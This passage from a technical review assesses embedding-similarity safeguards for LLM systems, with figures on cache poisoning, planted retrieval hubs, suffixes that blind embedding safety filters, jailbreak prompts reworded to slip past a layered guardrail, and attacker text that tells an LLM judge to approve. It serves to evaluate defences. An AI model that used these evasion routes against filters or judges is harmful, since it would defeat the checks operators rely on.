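Zhang, Liu and colleagues examine three defences:

- Adding a secret random string to every prompt before embedding it costs little, but it lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points.
- Refusing to store prompts that a small language model finds improbable adds no work when users look up answers. It can catch garbled text, but not a fluent attack.
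- Giving each user a separate cache prevents attacks on other users. But users then no longer benefit from one another's questions, so the provider has to run the model more often and store many near-identical entries.

Newer defences check more than the two questions' embeddings. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache returns the stored answer only if its opening is similar to those tokens. This reduced the share of planted entries that the cache returned from 79–95% to at most 4%. Harmless paraphrases still matched 85–93% of the time, and the cache kept an estimated 73–97% of its computing savings. The defence is weaker when the harmful part comes later in the answer, and 17% of such attempts succeeded.

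Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, start from the observation that a poisoned question has to do two things. It must resemble the victim's question, and it must make the model give a wrong answer. They assume that the model would answer an honest restatement correctly, so the poisoned question must contain something extra. Their software embeds shortened versions of each stored question in advance. When a new question q matches a stored question k, it computes the deletion gain:

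gain = highest cos(s, q) among the shortened versions s − cos(k, q)

Suppose a stored question matches a new question with a cosine of 0.91, and removing one phrase from the stored question raises the cosine to 0.96. The increase suggests that the phrase has nothing to do with the new question, because removing part of a genuine paraphrase usually lowers the cosine.

A harmless phrase such as "please answer briefly" can also produce a gain, so the software rejects a match only if the removed text also seems to have influenced the stored answer. This second check reduced the share of valid matches containing such phrases that the software rejected from 48%–94% to 6%–13%.

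The table shows the share of poisoned entries that each defence blocked when set to reject about 5% of valid matches. The machine-optimised attacks are the kind that achieved the 86.9% hit rate.

| Defence | Short fluent attacks | Templated fluent attacks | Machine-optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cutoff | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% |
| Improbable-text check | 4.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Secret string | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% |
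| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% |
| Deletion gain and answer check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% |

The attack with the most striking hit rate was also the easiest to stop. Raising the similarity cutoff was enough to block nearly all of it, though an attacker who knew the new cutoff could aim for a higher score. Fluent attacks are harder to stop because their similarity scores overlap with those of valid matches.

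LaCache did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, probably because the planted answers here were wrong facts, which can be worded much like the right ones. LaCache compares the openings of answers by embedding similarity, so it has the same trouble with small factual differences as other similarity checks. Its developers acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover subtle misinformation.

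The deletion method is also fast, adding about 0.02 milliseconds per match compared with 4.4 seconds for the judge. Attackers who adapted to it did better, but the most successful attack, in which the attacker knew the victim's exact question, worked 8.7% of the time, down from 58.7% without the defence.

A cache can still be inaccurate when attacks are blocked. In a collection of real chatbot prompts, with no attacker involved, only 15.8% of matches at a cutoff of 0.90 were valid. The defence removed 30.6% of the matches, nearly all of them wrong, but by these figures almost four in five of the rest would still be wrong.

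### Planted documents and artificial hubs

Chatbots that search a collection of documents are open to a similar attack. Someone who can add a document, for instance through a shared folder, may be able to make it appear in the results for many unrelated questions. Such a document is an artificial hub, like those that occur naturally in embedding spaces. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an image-search experiment in which one planted item was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 queries.

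A tool developed at Cisco runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each document appears among the top 20 results. It flags documents whose counts are far above the median, giving extra weight to those that appear for many different topics. In two collections of about 5,000 images, each with ten planted hubs (items designed to match many unrelated queries), the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten.

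Habler and colleagues also scanned a million ordinary web passages. Even the top 0.1% all scored below 10, compared with 13 to 17 for planted hubs, so a cutoff of 10 seems to separate ordinary passages from hubs. But the hub scores came from the much smaller test collections, and the researchers didn't plant any hubs among the million passages.

A scan after the fact leaves a planted document in use until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, test each document before adding it to the collection:

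hub score = test questions for which the document would enter the top ten / all test questions

With 100,000 documents and 5,571 test questions, an average document is in the top ten for about 0.6 questions. The system holds a document back for review if it is in the top ten for more than 0.0007 of the questions, or about four.

At the main attack setting, this check caught every hub built directly as a vector, whether the hub was designed to attract all queries or only those on one topic. Hubs that had to exist as actual text are a more realistic test, and the check caught 91% of those on average and 79% in the worst of five runs. It also held back about 1% of ordinary documents and added 3.1% to the time needed to store a document. The results depend on the encoder. With E5-large, the check caught only 58% of the topic-specific hubs.

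The main difficulty is that the check held back 86% of natural hubs, which are documents legitimately relevant to many questions. These documents have the same score pattern as planted ones. Pathak and Sharma suggest using a document's source to tell them apart, but they have not built a system that combines source information with the check.

The two studies' findings on hubs aimed at one topic seem to conflict. Habler and colleagues found none of these hubs when reviewers could check only as many items as there were planted hubs, because harmless hubs that matched a wider range of queries filled the list. They found all of them when they limited the scan to the topic's own queries. Pathak and Sharma found no benefit from checking topics separately, but they used a fixed cutoff instead of a limited list, so a harmless hub couldn't displace a harmful one. Still, a hub in a small, isolated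 subject could escape both of their checks.

A document planted to answer a single question isn't a hub, so counting how often it appears won't reveal it. Other defences examine the search itself or its results. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that limit the influence of planted text within the search system, partly by dividing documents into parts. These methods lowered attack success across four kinds of planted document and four search models. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a check that examines the retrieved documents as a group before the language model uses them. The check requires no extra training or further calls to a language model.

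### Re-centring the embeddings

Moderation filters face the second kind of error as well as the first. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, found that short additions to a text can reduce the accuracy of embedding-based safety filters almost to chance. They trace this weakness to the crowding of embeddings around a shared direction, and propose removing what the embeddings have in common. The operator averages the embeddings of many texts, subtracts this average ē from each embedding e, and scales the result back to length 1:

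re-centred embedding = (e − ē) / ‖e − ē‖

Suppose two unrelated texts have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.64, entirely because of the first number. If the average over all texts is (0.8, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.

In tests with one encoder and three types of classifier, re-centring restored most or all of the AUROC that the filters had lost. It also raised their AUROC on unaltered text. Standardisation, a different adjustment of the embeddings, gave little protection.

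Liang, Sun and colleagues write that re-centring can eradicate the risk from the additions they found. But they found those additions using the original embeddings, and they didn't test whether an attacker who knows about the defence could find additions that work after re-centring.

Two of the same researchers later tested the idea on ordinary tasks. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, compare subtraction with a variant that removes only the part of each embedding that points in the average direction. For an average direction u of length 1, the variant is:

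corrected embedding = (e − (e · u)u) / ‖e − (e · u)u‖

The variant is less sensitive to errors in estimating the average. It clearly improved classification for 29 of 38 encoders and clearly worsened it for none, although the researchers had deliberately added encoders with a large shared component. The gains were small, less than one percentage point for the four such encoders they examined in detail. Full whitening, a stronger correction that evens out the variation in all directions, lowered the scores of all five encoders they tried it on.

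Re-centring is therefore an easy precaution for encoders with a large shared component. An operator who adopts it has to convert all stored embeddings and choose new cutoffs, because the cosines change.

### Reworded prompts against several layers

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, tested what happens when an attacker rewords prompts specifically to escape a similarity check. Their system has three layers:

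1. It compares each prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts and computes a score from the three most similar.
2. A language model compares the remaining prompts with summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers.
3. After the chatbot answers, the system compares the answer with about 900 stored answers from successful jailbreaks.

The researchers had a language model reword 1,440 jailbreak prompts to lower their similarity to the stored ones. The table shows how many got through.

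| Stage | Reworded prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the similarity check | 232 | 16.1% |
| Also passed the strategy check | 48 | 3.3% |
| Succeeded against the chatbot | 20 | 1.4% |

Without rewording, 6.9% of the prompts passed both input checks and 4.9% succeeded. Rewording therefore helped prompts get past the similarity check but made the attack less successful overall. Chang and colleagues suggest that rewording may have weakened the features that made the prompts work.

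This is encouraging, but the rewording targeted only the first layer. An attacker could also test prompts against the later layers, or try both the original and reworded version of each prompt. The chatbot, ChatGLM3-6B, was chosen for its weak safety training, so a model with stronger safety training might refuse more of the prompts that get through.

The layers also add delay and false alarms. The input checks took 6.8 seconds per prompt on average, and the output check another 3.6. The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. One of these, a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome, matched a stored "jailbreak" that was itself a request for a travel itinerary. The fault therefore lay partly in the library, which the system had filled automatically from public collections.

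### What to trust a similarity stage with

A high similarity score between a prompt and a known attack is still useful when inputs are hostile, because attackers trying to get past a filter have no reason to raise the score. An operator can use high scores to block copies and light edits of old attacks, or to send prompts for review. A low score is much weaker evidence that a prompt is safe, because an attacker can reword a prompt to lower its score.

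If a similarity stage sends only flagged prompts to a slower check by a language model, every prompt whose rewording evades the flag skips that check. *GuardrailAgent* instead sends the unflagged prompts to the next check. Nearly all harmless prompts are unflagged, so a similarity stage used this way adds protection without saving much computation.

A high score also shouldn't be enough to authorise anything when an outsider could have written the stored text. Before a system gives one user an answer generated for another user's question, or repeats a stored action such as a trade, it needs to check more than the similarity of the two questions. Without such a check, separate caches for each user are safer, though they save less. A system can still use similarity to choose which documents a chatbot consults, provided that it treats them as untrusted text and the operator controls who can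 add them.

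## Alternatives to a similarity cutoff and how to test them

If a similarity score is not enough, a developer can change the encoder, have a model read both texts together, or compare something other than whole-text embeddings. Each option makes its own errors, so it needs the same testing as the cutoff it replaces.

### Training an encoder on negation

Training pairs determine what an encoder treats as similar, so the most direct fix is to train on pairs that differ by a negation. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, GPT-3.5 generated such pairs by rewriting each of about 31,000 sentences in six ways. Four versions negated the sentence, for example by adding "not" or by saying that a flying plane "is grounded", and two added a hedge such as "reportedly". Training then moved MPNet's embedding of each sentence towards the hedged versions and away from the negated ones.

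The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. The table gives the results on larger tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting queries (guessing gives 25%) | 8.1% | 40.6% |
| Queries that exclude something (guessing gives 50%) | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| General search, out of 100 | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Clustering, out of 100 | 43.7 | 36.9 |
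| Classification, out of 100 | 65.1 | 69.7 |

The retrained encoder does better than guessing on contrasting queries but still fails on most of them, and it is worse than the original encoder at search and clustering. The negation examples caused most of this decline. On a smaller set of search tasks, training on them alone lowered the score from 48.5 to 30.9. Training on the hedged examples alone barely changed the score (48.8) but also barely helped with negation. A developer can avoid some of this decline by keeping the original encoder for search and using the retrained one only to compare the results.

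This training could also make one safety problem worse. It treats a hedged sentence as a match for the original, and its list of hedging words includes "should" and "may". A guard that has to detect a change from "must" to "should" needs the opposite training, so its developers would have to generate their own examples, with softened obligations as negatives.

### Reweighting the numbers in an embedding

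Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the numbers in its embeddings that respond to negation. The method needs examples that consist of a text, a paraphrase and a negated version. A cosine is a sum with one term for each number in the embedding, so the software can calculate how much each number contributes to the text's similarity with the paraphrase and with the negation. The average difference between these contributions, rescaled so that the largest is 1, is vₖ for number k. The weight is then:

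weight of number k = e^(a × vₖ)

The developer chooses the value of a, and higher values make the weights more unequal. The software multiplies both embeddings by the weights before computing the cosine.

Suppose a text is at (1, 3), its negation at (−1, 3) and a paraphrase at (2, 1). The negation has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the text, and the paraphrase has 0.71. Weighting the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1 changes the vectors to (3, 3), (−3, 3) and (6, 1). The negation's cosine with the text then falls to 0, and the paraphrase's rises to 0.81.

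Real encoders gained much less. Across eight encoders, the paraphrase scored higher than a simple negation in 81.9% of cases, up from 77.3%. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell by about one point.

The weights work best on the kind of negation they were fitted to. A harder test combines negations with antonyms and offers three possible paraphrases. On this test, weights fitted to simple negations raised average accuracy only from 58.6% to 61.0%. Weights fitted to 200 examples from the harder test raised it from 59.2% to 73.7%, and using 1,000 examples added little more.

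The main advantage is that an operator can apply the weights to stored embeddings instead of computing new ones. The operator can still use the unweighted versions for search or clustering by topic.

### Telling the encoder what to compare

Some encoders accept an instruction that names the property to compare, so one encoder could in principle group texts by topic for one task and by intent for another. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. They instructed the encoder Instructor-Large to represent each solution's style of step-by-step reasoning, but the resulting groups were about time, money and counting objects, much like those from an ordinary encoder without instructions.

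Instructor-Large dates from 2023, and newer encoders may follow instructions better, though Cao's results suggest that this varies. Only two of the four encoders that accept instructions did better than encoders of similar size on the harder negation test. A safer way to choose the property is to embed only a written description of it, as Clio does.

### Reading both texts together

A cross-encoder can compare "withhold" in one text directly with "administer" in the other, but the meaning of its score depends on its training. The cross-encoder in the HaluEval test, for example, was trained to score relevance and did almost as badly as embeddings.

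NLI models are trained to judge whether one text entails another, which is closer to what many safety tools need than similarity is. The order of the two texts matters. "Withhold the drug from participants with chest tightness or fainting" entails "Withhold the drug from participants with chest tightness", but the second does not entail the first. If the second is a rewrite of the first, a check that runs only from original to rewrite will miss the deleted condition. A tool that checks for equivalence has to run the model in both directions and accept a rewrite only if each version entails the other. NLI models learn mostly from statements, while an instruction is neither true nor false. This may be one reason the model in the Frias audit did little better than chance on separately written instructions.

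An LLM judge is more flexible because the developer can write the question. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that when Llama 3 read each query together with the two documents in the test of contrasting queries, it chose the right document for both queries in 74.0% of cases, compared with 40.6% for the retrained encoder. Llama 3 is about 70 times as large as that encoder, so reading the texts together probably explains only part of the difference.

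LLM judges may do better with a clear choice than with a fine scale. When Llama 3 rated the similarity of two sentences from −1 to 1, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the correct scores, compared with 0.56 for the retrained encoder.

### Retrieve, then judge

A tool can avoid reading every pair by using the two-stage design of the LLM decontaminator. A nearest-neighbour search finds the k documents closest to each test item, and a judge reads only those pairs. A keyword search can add documents that the encoder ranks too low, and a person can check the pairs that the judge accepts.

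With 500 test items and 100 candidates each, the judge makes 50,000 decisions. At 4.4 seconds per decision, the time the judge needed in the semantic cache tests, this takes about 61 hours on one machine. Comparing every item with a million documents would require 500 million decisions and take about 70 years on the same machine.

Retrieval also reduces false alarms. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated pairs, it produces at most 500 false alarms with retrieval and about 5 million without it.

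The disadvantage is that the judge can't find duplicates that the search misses. If the search returns 80% of the real duplicates and the judge recognises 95% of those, the system finds 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of all real duplicates, and even a perfect judge would raise that only to 80%.

A developer can estimate how many duplicates the search misses by having the judge read a random sample of lower-ranked pairs. Suppose it reads 1,000 of the pairs ranked 101st to 1,000th and finds two duplicates. There are 500 × 900 = 450,000 such pairs, so the search has missed roughly 900 duplicates. An estimate based on two cases is rough, but it would be a good reason to raise k.

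*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, measured how well embedding similarity predicted the judge's verdicts. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.88 for the models' answers, depending on the model, but only 0.70 to 0.76 for whole questions that the models had tried to reconstruct. A similarity score could therefore replace the judge in some of the clearest cases among short answers, but would be a poor substitute on longer texts.

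### Errors, delay and manipulation of judges

LLM judges agree well with people on easy cases. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, had three people and GPT-4 decide which of two outputs better fitted a description, such as "more dishonest". On the 75% of examples where all three people agreed, GPT-4 gave the same answer 97% of the time. Over all 200 examples, it matched the majority slightly less often than the individual annotators did. Agreement on clear cases is weak evidence of agreement on ambiguous ones, which a similarity stage is especially likely to pass on to the judge. The judge in the HaluEval test, for example, had a 7% false alarm rate but missed a third of the false answers.

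One way to handle ambiguous prompts is to have the judge model compare both readings. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write the strongest case that a prompt is safe, then the strongest case that it is unsafe, and to compare the two before labeling the prompt. For unsafe prompts, the model also lists the words that led to the decision. A developer can test that explanation by checking whether the decision depends on those words.

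Islam and colleagues report better results than earlier guardrails on three benchmarks. But the model has to write three passages before it reaches a decision, which delays every prompt, so they limit the length of each passage.

A judge may also read text written by an attacker, and it may follow an instruction in that text to approve the match. Developers can mark the texts as material to evaluate and accept only a fixed set of answers, but neither measure removes the risk. If the same judge is used as a training reward, the model being trained may also learn to exploit it, as happened with the critiques that repeated their points.

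### Scoring each part separately

Some failures occur because a single similarity score has to summarise several conditions. This is clear in research on encoders that embed images and captions in the same space, because a researcher can check whether an object is in the picture. *Similarity Is Not Logic* reports that CLIP, a widely used encoder of this type, ranked images almost identically for queries of the form "a dog" and "no dog" (rank correlation 0.94). For the negative queries, an image without the object scored higher than one with it only 11.2% of the time.

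The captions' embeddings contain some information about negation. The researchers split each embedding into the part explained by the object names and the remainder, then gave the remainder more weight. This raised accuracy from 12% to about 66% for "no A", but didn't help for "neither A nor B" because the remainder pointed in the wrong direction. Encoders may therefore represent negation in a way the similarity score can't use, but this explanation fits simple negations better than compound ones.

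The proposed solution is factored inference:

1. A language model splits the query into objects and marks each as wanted or unwanted.
2. The encoder scores each object against the image, and a calibration formula converts the cosine to a value p between 0 and 1.
3. The software replaces p with 1 − p for unwanted objects.
4. It combines the values by a rule. For "and", it uses the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value.

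Suppose someone searches for "umbrella and no person". The first image scores 0.9 for umbrella and 0.8 for person, and the second scores 0.8 and 0.1. Ordinary similarity behaves roughly like an average, which gives 0.85 and 0.45, so the image with the person ranks first. Factored inference subtracts the person scores from 1, giving 0.2 and 0.9, and then takes the harmonic mean of each image's two scores. The results are 0.33 and 0.85, so the image without the person ranks first.

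The full method uses this result to correct the ordinary similarity score, which also reflects the scene and style. In a test with two captions per image, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.3% to 85.5%, compared with 73.2% for the best retrained version of CLIP. Ordinary search results barely changed. Accuracy was 90.4% when the encoder detected all the objects reliably and 76.0% when it detected at least one unreliably, so the rules can't make up for poor detection.

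#### Whether one embedding can reject anything

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, offer a mathematical reason for the failure. In their simplified model, an image has a positive amount of every object it contains and none of the others. Let α be the amount of "traffic light" in an image and β the amount in the query "a car without a traffic light". If two images differ only in that one has a traffic light, then:

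score without the traffic light − score with it = −α × β

The image without the traffic light ranks higher only if β is negative. But training pulls the query towards matching images, none of which has a traffic light, so it doesn't push β below 0. At β = 0, the two images tie, so a traffic light doesn't lower an image's score as it should.

This proof covers only the part of contrastive training that pulls matching pairs together. The other part pushes mismatched pairs apart and could make β negative. Kim, Choi and colleagues argue that in practice this second part teaches the model a general response to negation instead of one specific to the object. A single embedding that rejects an object is therefore possible in principle, but ordinary training may not produce one.

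They also tested searches in which some images always contained the unwanted object, using a ranking score where 100 is perfect. CLIP scored 63.2, and the best retrained version scored 72.9. Removing the unwanted object's direction from the query gave 73.2, and subtracting a separate score for that object gave 82.8.

#### Fields and rules for text

A text tool can use the same principle by extracting the important parts of an instruction and comparing them one by one. The table shows how this could work for a clinical rule.

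| Field | Original | Rewrite | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | withhold | withhold | exact |
| Drug | study drug | trial medication | judge |
| Condition | chest tightness | a tight chest | judge |
| Strength | must | should | exact |

The check rejects this rewrite because "must" has become "should". An exact comparison can also catch a changed dose or time limit. These are the changes that the drift guard in the Frias audit handled worst.

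This approach is weakest at extraction, because a language model may fill in a field wrongly, and no rule will catch a change that no field covers, such as a new exception two sentences later. The image results don't show how often either problem would occur with text. The approach best suits short instructions with a predictable structure.

### Embeddings with named features

An ordinary embedding doesn't reveal which of its numbers reflect topic and which reflect style. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's internal vector x into a much longer list of features, most of them 0, from which it can approximately rebuild x:

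features = σ(W₁x + b₁)
x ≈ W₂ × features + b₂

Here σ is a function that can set weak features to 0, and training finds W and b. Because only a few features are active at once, each tends to correspond to something a person can name. A language model names each feature by comparing passages that activate it with passages that don't.

Jiang and colleagues ran texts through Llama 3.3 and kept the highest value of each feature in each text. An analyst can then use only the features related to the question. With features about step-by-step reasoning, the maths solutions fell into groups such as those that used "First" and "Then" and those that used "so" and "since". The instructed encoder failed to produce this grouping.

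The new groups were harder to describe. When a language model sorted the solutions again using only the group descriptions, it returned 55% to 75% of each new group's members to that group, compared with 52% to 98% for the instructed encoder's topic groups.

Features can also separate a text that has a property from a text about that property. A search for "model stuck in repetitive loop" with an ordinary encoder returned a document that discussed loops. The same search with features returned a text that kept repeating a French phrase. The same approach revealed that many maths examples in a public training set ended with "I hope it is correct". The model trained on that set had learned to add the phrase, even to some programming answers.

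The method cost between half and an eighth as much as using language models alone to describe differences between datasets, but it costs more than ordinary embeddings. It also depends on how the features are named, because the software finds relevant features by comparing their names with the analyst's question using embedding similarity, so some of the original problem remains.

Only 61,521 of the autoencoder's 65,536 features had descriptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire, the company that trained the autoencoder, removed many harmful features, which could be the ones most needed for moderation.

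*Xetrieval* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a search encoder's embeddings. The resulting named features help explain why a query matched a document, so an operator could check whether a match reflects shared intent or only a shared topic. This would help investigate errors even if the tool keeps its cutoff.

### Comparing the effects of phrases

For instructions to a language model, the important question is sometimes whether two phrases have the same effect on its output. Jones and colleagues built the Thesaurus Error Detector to find phrases whose effects differ from what people expect. For a phrase such as "enthusiastic", it works as follows:

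1. The model writes an output for a prompt that contains the phrase.
2. The software calculates how the internal representation of the same prompt without the phrase would have to change to make that output more likely. This direction of change is called a gradient.
3. It averages the gradients over 100 prompts to get one vector for the phrase.
4. It compares the vectors of different phrases by cosine similarity.
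5. People say whether they would expect each pair of phrases to have similar effects, and the software lists the disagreements.

A separate test then checks whether the listed effects occur. When Llama 3 wrote "enthusiastic" articles, GPT-4 judged them more dishonest than ordinary ones 97% of the time. In one such article, Llama 3 wrote that the James Webb telescope's detection of water vapour on Mars could be a sign of life.

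The method's predictions of unexpected side effects in Llama 3's writing were right 79.7% of the time on average. But when the researchers chose pairs using only people's expectations, without looking at the model, the GPT-4 judge still found the side effect 48.1% of the time, so some of the apparent successes may reflect how readily GPT-4 finds such differences. The method was much weaker at predicting when a phrase would fail to have an expected effect. Those predictions were right 28.0% of the time, compared with 12.2% when pairs were chosen from people's expectations alone.

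The detector still uses a cosine cutoff to decide whether effects are similar, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 0.93 for Mistral, and it needs access to the model's internals. Jones and colleagues also tested only words and short phrases. To find out whether a rewritten system prompt works the same way as the original, a developer would therefore do better to run both versions and compare the outputs.

### A test protocol

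The same labelled pairs can test a cutoff, a retrained encoder and a judge:

1. State the relation that the tool needs as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the rewrite forbid everything that the original forbids?" Have two people label some pairs independently. If they often disagree, rewrite the question.
2. Label real inputs from every band of similarity, including the lowest. Add random pairs to find the score that unrelated texts get. In *From Small to Large*, this was 0.10 on average for answers and 0.21 for reconstructed questions.
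3. Write minimal reversals, including negations, swapped roles, changed numbers, softened obligations and deleted conditions. Write paraphrases that share few words with the original. Then add reversals with few shared words and paraphrases with many, so that wording alone can't give the answer away.
4. Hold out texts by an author who has seen neither the tool nor the other test texts. Fix every cutoff and judge prompt before using them.
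5. Report errors for each type of change, and calculate how many false alarms and missed cases to expect in real use.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the encoder, the judge or its prompt.

The third step matters even for the better encoders. In the Frias audit, the best cutoffs for pairs with many shared words and pairs with few differed by a median of 0.26, which a single average would hide. The fourth step guards against repairs that work only on their developer's own texts, as two did in that audit.

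#### From labelled pairs to error rates

Suppose a tool scores a million pairs, and people label 200 from each of four bands:

| Cosine | Pairs | Real cases among 200 labelled | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 1,000 | 120 | 600 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 9,000 | 20 | 900 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 90,000 | 2 | 900 |
| Below 0.7 | 900,000 | 0 | 0 |

A cutoff of 0.8 flags 10,000 pairs, of which an estimated 1,500 (15%) are real. Among the labelled pairs above the cutoff, 140 of 400 (35%) are real. This share is higher because the highest band makes up half of the labelled sample but only a tenth of the flagged pairs.

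The tool appears to find 1,500 of 2,400 real cases, or 62.5%. But the lowest band is so large that it could still hold many cases, even though a sample of 200 pairs contained none. By a common rule of thumb, up to 3/200, or 1.5%, of the pairs in that band could be real cases. That would add 13,500 cases to the total, and the tool would be finding only about 9% of them all. Labelling 3,000 pairs in that band without finding a case would lower the upper limit from 13,500 missed cases to 900.

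If no method passes the test, the developer can narrow what the tool decides. Frias suggests using a similarity gate only to judge how much the wording has changed, which cosine measures well. The gate could then alert a reviewer to a heavily rewritten instruction, but a high similarity score would not count as approval.

#### After an encoder change

Embedding a large library again takes time. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes a small model, trained on texts embedded by both the old and new encoders, that lets a search keep using the old stored embeddings. It recovered 95% to 99% of the search accuracy of a full re-embedding, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

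After an encoder update, the old cutoff needs a new test even if search accuracy is good. Frias recommends adding two kinds of pairs to a component's automatic tests: pairs that share wording but reverse a decision, and pairs that agree in different words. These tests run whenever the encoder is updated, and a failure can block the update before the tool goes back into use.
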